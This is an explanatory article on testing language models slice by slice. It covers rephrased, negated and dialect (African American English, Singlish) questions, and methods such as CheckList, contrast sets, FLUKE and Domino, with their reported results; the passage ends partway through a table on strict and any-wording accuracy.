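# Testing language models on rephrased questions, negation and dialects, slice by slice

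## What a slice is and why one accuracy figure is not enough

In slice-based evaluation, evaluators divide a machine learning model's test questions into groups that share a stated property, called slices, and measure the model's accuracy on each slice separately. With language models, they use this method to find out whether a model that answers a question correctly still does so when someone rewords the question, adds a "not" to it, or asks it in a dialect.

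A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model differs from the product people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

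A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Leading models score over 90% on MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, which consists of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Benchmarks are quick to run, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The result is usually a single number called accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A model that answers 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 90%.

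A slice is a set of examples that share a property that means something to a person, such as containing the word "not", so a random sample of questions is not a slice. The term comes from work on other kinds of data. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) applied it to census records, where one slice might contain everyone whose recorded sex is female, and pointed out that overall performance may not reflect performance on smaller slices. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), a software toolkit for testing language models, made slices out of text, for instance by selecting every test example that contains a negation.

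A slice also needs a comparison group, such as the questions in the same benchmark that contain no negation. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two, in percentage points. If a model correctly answers 90% of the questions without negation and 40% of the negated ones, the gap is 50 points.

### One question in three forms

Take a simple question with two options.

| Form | Question | Correct answer |
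|---|---|---|
| Original | Which of these animals is a mammal, the dolphin or the shark? | The dolphin |
| Paraphrase | Of the dolphin and the shark, which one belongs to the mammals? | The dolphin |
| Negated | Which of these animals is not a mammal, the dolphin or the shark? | The shark |

A paraphrase is a rewording that asks for the same information and has the same correct answer. In this example, negation reverses the answer. A negation cue is the word or part of a word that negates, such as "not" here, "never", or the "un-" in "unsafe". The correct answer switches to the other option only because there are two options and exactly one of them is a mammal. If the question listed one mammal and three fish, the negated version would have three correct answers, and its author would have to write new options.

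Suppose a model answers "the dolphin" to the original question, the paraphrase and the negated question. It is right on the first two and wrong on the third, so before scoring, evaluators must decide whether each new version of the question should have a different answer.

The three questions also show why a paired test is useful. In a paired test, evaluators compare each changed question with its own original. A separate collection of negated questions might cover harder subjects, and a low score on it could reflect the subjects rather than the negation. In a pair, the animals and the facts about them stay the same and only the form changes.

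A flip is a change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, between two versions of a question. If a model answers "the dolphin" to the original question and "the shark" to the paraphrase, that is a flip. The same two answers to the original and the negated question are not a flip, because both are correct.

### Dialects have their own grammar

A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or community. Standard English, which some studies call Standard American English, is the variety used in most published text and most benchmarks. The dialect that appears most often in language model research is African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in some studies. According to the survey chapter *African American English*, some African Americans speak it as their native variety and others as a second one. AAE varies by place, but its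 varieties share many core patterns.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) converts the Standard English sentence "She is always studying" in two ways. Leaving out the "is", which linguists call the zero copula, gives "She always studying". Applying the software's full set of African American English (AAE) rules gives "She always be studying".

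The "be" in that sentence is the habitual "be", which keeps the same form whatever the subject and indicates that an event recurs. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) illustrates it with "They be waking up too early". A speaker of AAE can distinguish "she running", which describes what she is doing now, from "she be running", which describes what she does regularly. *Black English for Lawyers* uses this pair to argue that lawyers in the United States need to know the difference. Standard English usually needs an extra word to express this regularity, as when *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) renders "He be doing too much" as "He is always doing too much".

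The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) rejected the long-held view that such forms are mistakes. It described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and called labels such as "ungrammatical" and "broken English" incorrect and demeaning.

A question written in a dialect is well formed, so it belongs in a different slice from questions with spelling or typing errors. If the dialect version preserves the meaning of the Standard English version, both have the same correct answer, and a model that misses it has made an error.

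### What an average can hide

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 contain a negation. A model answers 90% of the ordinary questions correctly and 40% of the negated ones.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 90% | 855 |
| Negated | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 87.5% | 875 |

The overall figure is 87.5%, only 2.5 points below what the model would have scored if it had handled negation as well as everything else. The reason is the size of the slice. Overall accuracy equals the accuracy on the comparison group minus the slice's share of the questions multiplied by the gap:

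90 − (0.05 × 50) = 87.5

A small slice can therefore contain a very large gap and barely move the total. If these are two-option questions, guessing would give about 50%, so the model's 40% on negated questions is no better than guessing. (Fifty questions are few, and the 40% carries a wide margin of error.)

Overall accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order for someone who needs negation to work. If a second model answers 94% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the negated ones correctly, it gets 893 and 5 right, for an overall accuracy of 89.8%. It ranks above the first model but is considerably worse on the negation slice.

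Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, deliberately produced a failure of this kind. They trained an image model to detect neckties on photographs selected so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together. The model was correct for 99.1% of people without neckties, but for only 51.9% of those in this group who wore glasses. Glasses wearers can have made up no more than about 2% of the group, or the overall figure would have been lower.

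Averages can also hide changes in individual answers when evaluators compare two versions of the same test. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in both the original and paraphrased versions, its accuracy is unchanged, but 8 questions may have flipped from correct to incorrect while 8 others flipped the opposite way. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) calculated the change in the average score and the average change per question for a set of published results in which the test added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the average score was 0.68 percentage points. The median of the average change per question, counting rises and falls alike, was 6.78 points, about ten times as much.

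*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, accepts mean accuracy for headline comparisons but considers it insufficient on its own. It also asks evaluators to keep the full record of inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the capabilities of current systems as "jagged", very strong on some tasks and weak on others, and therefore hard to assess with a single metric. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes a fairness argument, warning that results without a breakdown by group erase the experience of minorities. This is a particular concern when the slice is a dialect, because the results reflect how well a model serves the people who speak it.

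### What generalisation means

In these tests, generalisation means applying the same knowledge or skill when the form of the question changes. In the animal example, the knowledge is that dolphins are mammals and sharks are not. A model that has this knowledge and generalises well will apply it however the question is worded.

However, these changes test different abilities. A paraphrase tests the same knowledge in new words. A negated question also requires the model to process the "not", and a dialect question requires some knowledge of the dialect's grammar. We therefore cannot infer the size of the gap on one slice from the gap on another.

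NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If that population consists of questions in Standard English without negation, a model can have a high generalised accuracy and still fail on the same questions in another form.

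### How models produce answers

Results on slices depend on whether the model answers at once (direct answering) or first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning). Evaluators can request these steps in the instructions, and developers train some models, known as reasoning systems, to produce them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between answering directly and reasoning first with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained why that fitted. The reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with each clue and settled on the coffee bean. One riddle proves little about accuracy in general, but it shows why a result from direct answering may not hold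 when the same model reasons first. Many models also have adjustable reasoning effort. More effort generally improves performance at a higher cost, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report the setting next to the result.

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's calculations into text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software can pick a piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same question may get different answers on different runs. With deterministic decoding, the software always picks the most probable piece. Evaluators usually do this by setting a parameter called temperature to zero.

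The same input should then give the same output every time, but in practice some variation remains, for example because of how a provider processes several users' requests together. If a model's answer to an unchanged question sometimes differs between runs, a change in the answer between an original and its paraphrase in a paired test may have nothing to do with the wording. Evaluators can measure this background variation by running each question several times.

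The answer format matters too. Multiple-choice tests are simple to score, because the software only has to read the chosen letter or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. But guessing earns about 50% of the marks with two options and 25% with four. A free answer, which the model writes in its own words, is much harder to get right by luck but also harder to mark, since "the dolphin", "dolphins are" and "the first one" may all be correct. Evaluators often use another language model to do the marking, but it can also misread a negation or a dialect, so people should check a representative sample of its marks.

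A low score in any of these set-ups does not show that the model lacks a capability. A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, but a test records only what it did under one set of conditions. Pan and colleagues concentrate on cases where a model answers a question correctly in Standard English and incorrectly in a dialect. Unless the correct answer was a lucky guess, the model probably has the knowledge, and the evaluator still has to find out what prevented it from using that knowledge.

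## Choosing the slices

Evaluators can get a slice by filtering existing test questions by a property, rewriting existing questions, commissioning people to write new ones, or searching a model's errors for groups that nobody has defined yet.

| Way of obtaining a slice | What it needs | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter existing questions | A rule or program that recognises the property | Can reuse answers the model has already given | There may be few matches, and they may differ from other questions in subject or difficulty |
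| Rewrite existing questions | Rewriting rules, or a language model and people to check its work | Every new question has its own original for comparison | A rewrite can change the meaning by accident |
| Commission new questions | Writers who know the task and the language | Covers cases that the benchmark lacks | Takes time, and writers overlook things |
| Search the errors | Marked answers and software that groups similar examples | Can find weaknesses nobody expected | The groups can mislead, so someone has to test each one |

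Filtering usually takes the fewest resources because evaluators can reuse the model's existing answers. Goel and colleagues recommend it to those with little computing power. But a filtered slice may be a weaker test of the property than its name suggests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. About 18% of the sentences contained a negation. On that slice the models were correct 91.5% and 93.9% of the time, almost as often as on the full set.

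The researchers then wrote simple sentences of their own, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and BERT failed on 84.8% of them. RoBERTa failed on only 7.2% of the same sentences, but it failed on 30.2% of sentences with neutral words between the negation and the praise it applied to. A sentence from a real review often contains other clues to the reviewer's opinion, which probably explains how a model can score well on sentences containing "not" without processing the "not".

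### Deciding beforehand what the answer should do

However evaluators obtain a slice, they have to state before the test whether the change in wording should leave the answer the same, reverse it, or move it in a known direction.

Ribeiro and colleagues built this step into a method called CheckList, which they adapted from software testing. The user fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation and handling names, and the columns are three types of test:

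- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known correct answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline should not affect whether the tweet counts as positive.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its score more positive.

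In 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed the invariance test on city and country names for 20.8% of tweets. Adding negative phrases made its score clearly more positive for 34.6%.

Invariance tests and many directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so they need no answer key and evaluators can run them on any text they have. But a model passes an invariance test if it gives the same wrong answer twice, so a test of question answering should also record whether the answers are correct.

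Contrast sets focus on changes that alter the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked specialists to make small edits to existing test examples. One sentence stated that an officer followed a normal progression once NASA had picked her as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before", with almost no other changes, reverses the order of the two events. An original example and its edited versions form one contrast set, and a model passes the set only if it answers all of them correctly. The researchers call the share of sets a model passes its contrast consistency.

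They did this for ten datasets, with a strong model of the time for each. Three of the results:

| Dataset | Score on originals | Score on edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The edited examples could have been harder than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and nobody answered examples they had written. Their score on the film reviews fell from 94.3 to 93.9. The largest human drop was 6.8 points, on a reading test called Quoref, where the model dropped 15.1. Extra difficulty may explain part of the model's drop, but not all of it.

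A suite needs both changes that should leave the answer the same, such as paraphrases, and changes that should reverse it, such as negations. A model that gives the same answer whatever the wording passes every test of the first kind and fails every test of the second. If evaluators ran only paraphrases, they could mistake this insensitivity for robustness. Negations alone aren't enough either, because a model that changes its answer at every rewording would pass them.

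Contrast sets can only show that a model fails. Specialists cannot write every possible edit, so a model that passes the ones they wrote may still fail on others.

### What it costs to write examples

Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edited example for most of their datasets, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Examples for a test of sentence structure took 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators do this work, since crowd workers may not know what the dataset is meant to measure. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because this would bias the examples towards that model's weaknesses.

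Templates make test sentences faster to write. In CheckList, a user can write a sentence with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and the software fills the gaps with every combination from lists of words. Five negations, ten verbs and ten things give 500 sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Google's service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from a template like this. But the sentences are repetitive, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles negation in longer or less regular text.

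Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how much the method helps people write tests. Eighteen participants with experience in language technology had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Six worked unaided, six received a list of capabilities to consider, and six received both the list and the templates.

| Average per participant | Unaided | List | List and templates |
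|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounted for most of the extra bugs. By the researchers' classification, nobody in the unaided group wrote a test of negation. Each group had only six people, and the participants rated the severity of their own bugs, although a new rater later gave nearly identical ratings overall. Even so, the result suggests that evaluators who rely on their own ideas will leave out whole slices.

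The method also helped people who already tested their model thoroughly. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service devised roughly 30 tests and, with the researchers' help, implemented about 20. The team found many bugs it had not known about, even though it already had its own benchmark for negation.

### Robustness Gym turns the steps into software

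Evaluators who wanted to filter, rewrite and write examples often had to combine several tools before Goel and colleagues put these operations into one toolkit, Robustness Gym. The toolkit also includes attacks, which are changes that exploit a model's weaknesses to make it fail.

The software first calculates and stores information about each example, such as its grammatical structure. A component called a SliceBuilder then uses this information to select or change examples. One SliceBuilder, for instance, takes a list of words such as "her" and "she" and returns every example that contains one of them. The toolkit's catalogue includes both changes that should affect the expected output and changes that should not, the same distinction as in CheckList. Users collect their slices in a TestBench, which records each slice's source and the steps that produced it, so that another team can repeat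 the evaluation. The software then reports the results for every slice.

The researchers tried the toolkit in a three-hour session with a member of a sentiment product team at Salesforce, a business software company. One of the researchers operated the software. The team was mainly worried about bias against identity groups, but the model did no worse than average on examples containing any of nine identity-related words. It did up to 18% worse on certain topics. Performance fell by 6% with typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a sentiment dataset from outside the company.

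The session covered 172 filtered slices, and performance dropped significantly on 12 of them. With that many slices, a few will seem weak by chance alone, so these 12 were candidates for a further check on other examples.

### FLUKE applies 17 changes to six tasks

CheckList and Robustness Gym leave much of the choice of tests to the user. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) offers a ready-made set of 17 changes to English text, with instructions a language model can follow to make them.

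| Group | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written form | Spelling, capitalisation, punctuation | "beautiful" → "beautifull" |
| Word structure | Derived words, compound words | "new" → "brand-new" |
| Sentence structure | Active to passive, swapped roles, added conjunctions | "Billy beat Tommy" → "Tommy was beaten by Billy" |
| Meaning | Replaced words, negation | "They were afraid of the robots" → "They were not afraid of the robots" |
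| Discourse | Linking words, words of judgement | "She turns her down" → "She coldly turns her down" |
| Varieties | Casual style, Singlish (Singaporean creole English) | "He would not say no" → "He dun wan say no" |
| Bias tests | Old-fashioned words, names and items from under-represented regions, length | "Anna tried again" → "Dongxin tried again" |

Four of the six tasks are classification tasks: finding names in text (entity recognition), working out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference), judging sentiment, and detecting contradictions in dialogue. The other two require the model to write an answer. GSM8K contains school math word problems. IFEval contains instructions, such as to use two bullet points, and software can check whether the model followed them.

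OpenAI's GPT-4o made the changes, and the researchers discarded versions that differed from the original by more characters than expected. For the classification tasks, four paid annotators checked each remaining example in two rounds. In the first, they decided whether the text contained the requested change and was still fluent, and they accepted 70% to 90% of examples for most kinds of change. In the second, they worked out the correct answer to the changed example without seeing the original. The researchers updated the correct answer where the change had altered it, and removed examples whose answer had become unclear. For mathematics and instructions, the researchers used only 13 of the changes and did the checking themselves. Each task ended up with about 100 examples per change.

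The researchers tested eight models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 are small models, which they trained further for each classification task. The other five are large models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answer without a separate reasoning stage, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models. The researchers gave the mathematics and instruction tasks only to the large models.

The results use an "unrobustness" score, U:

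U = (100 / N) × the sum of |m − o| over all N pairs

Here o is 1 if the model answered the original correctly and 0 if it did not, and m is the same for the changed version. For tasks with right and wrong answers, U is therefore the percentage of pairs that flipped. If 10 of 100 answers go from correct to incorrect and 5 go the opposite way, U is 15, although accuracy has fallen by only 5 points. (In entity recognition an answer can be partly right, so there U is the average size of the change in score.)

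| Change | Entity recognition | Coreference | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitalisation | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Singlish | 8.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Names and items from other regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Average of all changes tested | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 10.5 |

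These figures are averages over the models. Negation caused the most flips in both GSM8K and IFEval. In mathematics it affected the reasoning systems less, with a U of 7 for GPT-5 and 9 for DeepSeek R1, against 15 to 18 for the other three. In entity recognition, negation had less effect than the average change, as expected, since adding "not" to a sentence does not usually affect which words in it are names. The researchers argue for running the whole suite on a new task because a slice that is informative for one task can be uninformative for another.

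Reasoning did not help on every task. In entity recognition, DeepSeek R1 had an average U of 13.0, about twice that of Claude 3.5 or Llama 3.1. The researchers also told GPT-5 what kind of change they had made to each example, but this did not consistently improve its results.

Across the tasks, fluent changes flipped more answers on average than corrupted text did. The difference is clearest in coreference, where a spelling error flipped 5.5% of answers, Singlish 15.8%, and an ordinary passive sentence 26.2%. In GSM8K, the gap between spelling and Singlish is about two questions in a hundred, which is too small to support a conclusion. The researchers name two exceptions, both involving capital letters. In entity recognition, models rely on capital letters to spot names, and in IFEval, they often confused instructions about capital letters with the capital letters in the instruction itself.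 Even so, an evaluator who tests only typing errors may conclude too early that a model copes with varied wording.

U does not distinguish gains from losses. The highest figure for entity recognition, 25.8, comes from replacing names and objects with ones from under-represented regions, and in most of those cases the new names were easier for the models to identify. Answers that vary from run to run also raise U, so evaluators should compare low values with the variation on unchanged questions.

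Otmakhova and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. From the smallest model to the largest, U was 10, 2 and 2 for spelling, and 22, 17 and 18 for negation. They conclude that size helps only with superficial changes. Their results for negation support this, but U for casual style fell from 16 to 6, which suggests the benefit is slightly broader.

One possible objection is that GPT-4o was tested on examples it had made. For each kind of change, the researchers compared how often annotators accepted GPT-4o's examples with how well it handled that kind in the tests, and found no clear relationship. For example, it produced Singlish well but was still sensitive to Singlish in the tests.

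### Searching the errors for unknown slices

Filtering, rewriting and writing all require somebody to think of the property first. In one well-known medical case, nobody had thought of chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had come to rely on the drains. The models often made errors on patients without a drain, and a missed case among these patients could be fatal. The data might contain no label for drains, in which case developers could not filter by them.

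Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. **Embed.** A neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Domino uses networks trained on images paired with text, so a picture and a phrase that describes it also end up close together.
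2. **Cluster.** The software sorts the examples into groups that resemble each other and share the same kind of error.
3. **Describe.** The software averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the group. It then picks the closest match from a large collection of phrases.

The clustering step differs from ordinary grouping by similarity. For each example and each possible slice, the software multiplies four probabilities:

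P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(correct label | slice)^γ × P(model's answer | slice)^γ

The method adds these products over all the slices to get the probability of the example, then adjusts the slices to make the whole dataset as probable as it can. If γ were zero, only the embedding would count, and each slice would contain similar images whether or not the model had classified them correctly. A larger γ favours slices whose images share the same correct label and the same model prediction, such as collapsed lungs classified as healthy.

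To measure how often this works, the researchers built 1,235 test cases in which they already knew the model's weakness, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, a certain type of example was rare in training. In others, it had many wrong labels, or a feature such as the chest drain tended to occur with the correct answer. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and its first choice of description was exactly right in 35%. The researchers warn that such a tool could give a false sense of security and advise users to keep running standard evaluations on representative test sets.

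### Testing what people conclude from a discovered slice

A group of errors is of little use until someone can say what the errors have in common, and that person may be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often people correctly identify what the errors share. They ran Domino and another discovery method, PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in photographs. As a baseline, they drew random samples of the model's errors.

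Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images. For every group they wrote a hypothesis about where the model performs poorly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected images that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if that accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. They found enough matching images to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

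| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The test was also somewhat lenient, because the researchers took the matching images from the same collection the algorithms had searched rather than from a holdout set (examples kept aside to check a pattern found on other examples).

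Hypotheses that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. Among hypotheses from the two discovery methods that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms pick out errors. If a model detects most stop signs in snow but misses 15 of them, an algorithm can put those 15 in one group, and a person who sees the group will conclude that snow causes the errors. To discover the mistake, the person would also have to look at the snowy pictures that the model got right.

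The three participants who looked at each group also often disagreed about it. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from the discovery methods, and they gave three different explanations for 30%. An evaluator should therefore treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis, write down its definition, and test it on new examples that fit the definition, whether or not the model failed on them before.

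### Later discovery methods

Active slice discovery involves a person earlier, while the software is still forming the group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single error. GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it tends to associate cold places with the north. The software could then propose a similar question, about moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, and a person would confirm that the answer contains the same mistake. Each confirmation helps the software decide which example to propose next.

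The experiment used online comments from a dataset on toxic language and the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. The most efficient approach was to request labels for the examples the software was least certain of. For one difficult slice, based on readers' reactions to the comments, this approach reached 85.8% accuracy in recognising members after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Slices based on identity, such as comments about Christians, were easier, probably because they share obvious words. Because people had already defined all of these slices, the experiment shows that the method can learn to recognise a known slice from few labels, but it does not show how well the method would find an unknown one.

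*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of errors using the model's own calculations. Domino's descriptions come from a separate network, so they may mention something that played no part in the error. CB-SLICE works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use those predictions to reach a final answer, such as "melanoma". It identifies the concepts that most affect the final answer, groups the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts, and names the concepts that best account for each group. The method requires this structure, which ordinary language models lack.

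BehaviorBox (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), which compares two language models, is the most directly useful of these methods for text. It needs no questions or correct answers. For every word in a large collection of text, the software records an embedding of the word in context and the probability that each model assigned to it. A second network then breaks these records down into 3,000 features. The software keeps the features on which the two models clearly differ. Another language model labels each one, and the researchers correct or discard the labels where necessary.

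The researchers applied the method to about 80 million words and to models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular, among other things, a difference that would not show in an average over the whole collection. However, predicting the next word of a vernacular text is a different task from answering a question written in it. The evidence for the method is also largely the researchers' own inspection of the features. They present it as a way to find hypotheses, which evaluators can then test with a tool such as CheckList. For vernacular, evaluators would rewrite benchmark questions in a specific dialect and compare a model's results on the two versions.

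## Testing rephrased questions

A paraphrase test is the simplest kind of rewritten slice because the correct answer should stay the same. The difficulty is making sure that it does. If a rewording changes the question's meaning, the evaluator will wrongly count a sensible answer as the model's error.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a procedure that other evaluators can copy:

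1. Write several paraphrases of each question. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, do this and gave it varied hints, such as to reorder the clauses, switch from active to passive, or adopt a polite or casual tone.
2. Discard near-copies. Software counts the words that the paraphrase shares with the original and divides by the length of the shorter text. It keeps the paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8.
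3. Check the meaning with software. GPT-4.1-mini answers yes or no to whether the two questions ask the same thing. A second model, which judges whether one text follows from another, must find that each version follows from the other.
4. Have people check a sample. Five annotators went through about 1,250 pairs and decided whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing".
5. Run every version under the same settings, with the same instructions, marking criteria and deterministic decoding.

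One paraphrase of the earlier question, "Which of these animals is a mammal, the dolphin or the shark?", is "Of the dolphin and the shark, which one belongs to the mammals?" Each question has 12 words and they share six, so the overlap is 0.5 and the paraphrase passes step 2. If the writer had only swapped the two animals, the overlap would be 1 and the software would discard the result. "Which of the two feeds its young on milk, the dolphin or the shark?" also passes step 2 and has the same correct answer, but it should fail step 3 because it is about a different fact.

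The annotators agreed with the software on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. These are high figures, but small fault rates add up when each question has many paraphrases. GSM8K questions had 8.44 on average. If every disagreement was a faulty paraphrase that the software had let through, and the faults fell at random, about half of the questions would have at least one:

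1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 0.49

(Some of these faults will be too slight to affect the answer.)

Faulty paraphrases distort the results of strong models the most, because strong models make few errors of their own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 paraphrases have a different correct answer from the original, and a model gets 98% of the other 950 right. The evaluator will record 69 errors, of which only 19 are the model's. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of paraphrases to estimate how many are faulty, and also check the failures to see how many of the recorded errors come from faulty paraphrases.

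### Small changes in the average, many changes in the answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two Llama models and seven Qwen models. The questions came from random subsets of SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. The models answered in their own words. For the factual questions, four judge models marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the researchers accepted a mark only if at least three judges agreed, including both OpenAI judges.

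Average accuracy over all the wordings was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest change was a fall of 7.3 points, from 80.7% to 73.5% before rounding, for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500. (The number in such a name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside it.)

The individual answers changed far more. The researchers took the label that a model's answers received most often across all wordings of a question, which they call the majority vote, and compared it with the label for the original wording. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the two differ. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA, in per cent:

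| Model | Original accuracy | Average over wordings | Majority-vote accuracy | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 23.1 |

In the last row, Qwen-3 1.7B has the same accuracy on the original wording as under the majority vote, yet the label changed for 89 of the 385 questions (23.12%). We calculated from the study's flip rates that the model went from correct to not correct on 22 questions and the other way on 22 others, so the total stayed at 65 correct answers. The other 45 changes, about half, were between an incorrect answer and no attempt. These don't affect the number of correct answers, but a user would still notice whether the model gives a wrong answer or says it does not know.

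The same caution applies to a stricter measure of disagreement, the share of paraphrase sets in which a model's answers received at least two different labels. On GSM8K, this share was 47.55% for the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, and 15.05% for GPT-4.1. Qwen-3 1.7B had a similarly high share on SimpleQA, 47.17%, but it answered at least one wording correctly for only 2.4% of those questions, so nearly all of its conflicts were between giving a wrong answer and not attempting one.

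Larger models were generally more stable, and the Qwen-3 models were more stable on average when they reasoned step by step. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA at all six sizes of Qwen-3, for example from 15.7% to 8.0% for the 8B model, but raised it on SimpleQA at four of the six. The results may differ because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model cannot work out by thinking for longer.

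A weakness of the design is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, helped check them and mark the answers, and was also one of the models tested. Evaluators who repeat the study should use different models for these jobs and run each original question several times to measure how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

### Strict and any-wording accuracy

Strict accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording tested, and any-wording accuracy is the share that it answers correctly in at least one. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 76.3% on the original wording, a strict accuracy of 58.5% and an any-wording accuracy of 85.7%. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was 38.3% on the original wording, its strict accuracy was 25.0% and its any-wording accuracy was 49.2%.

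Both measures depend on how many wordings the evaluator tries. If a model has probability p of answering each wording correctly, and the k wordings are independent of each other, then

strict accuracy = p^k

any-wording accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Number of wordings | Strict accuracy if p = 90% | Any-wording accuracy if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 51% |
| 6 | 53% | 88% |
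| 11 | 31% | 98% |

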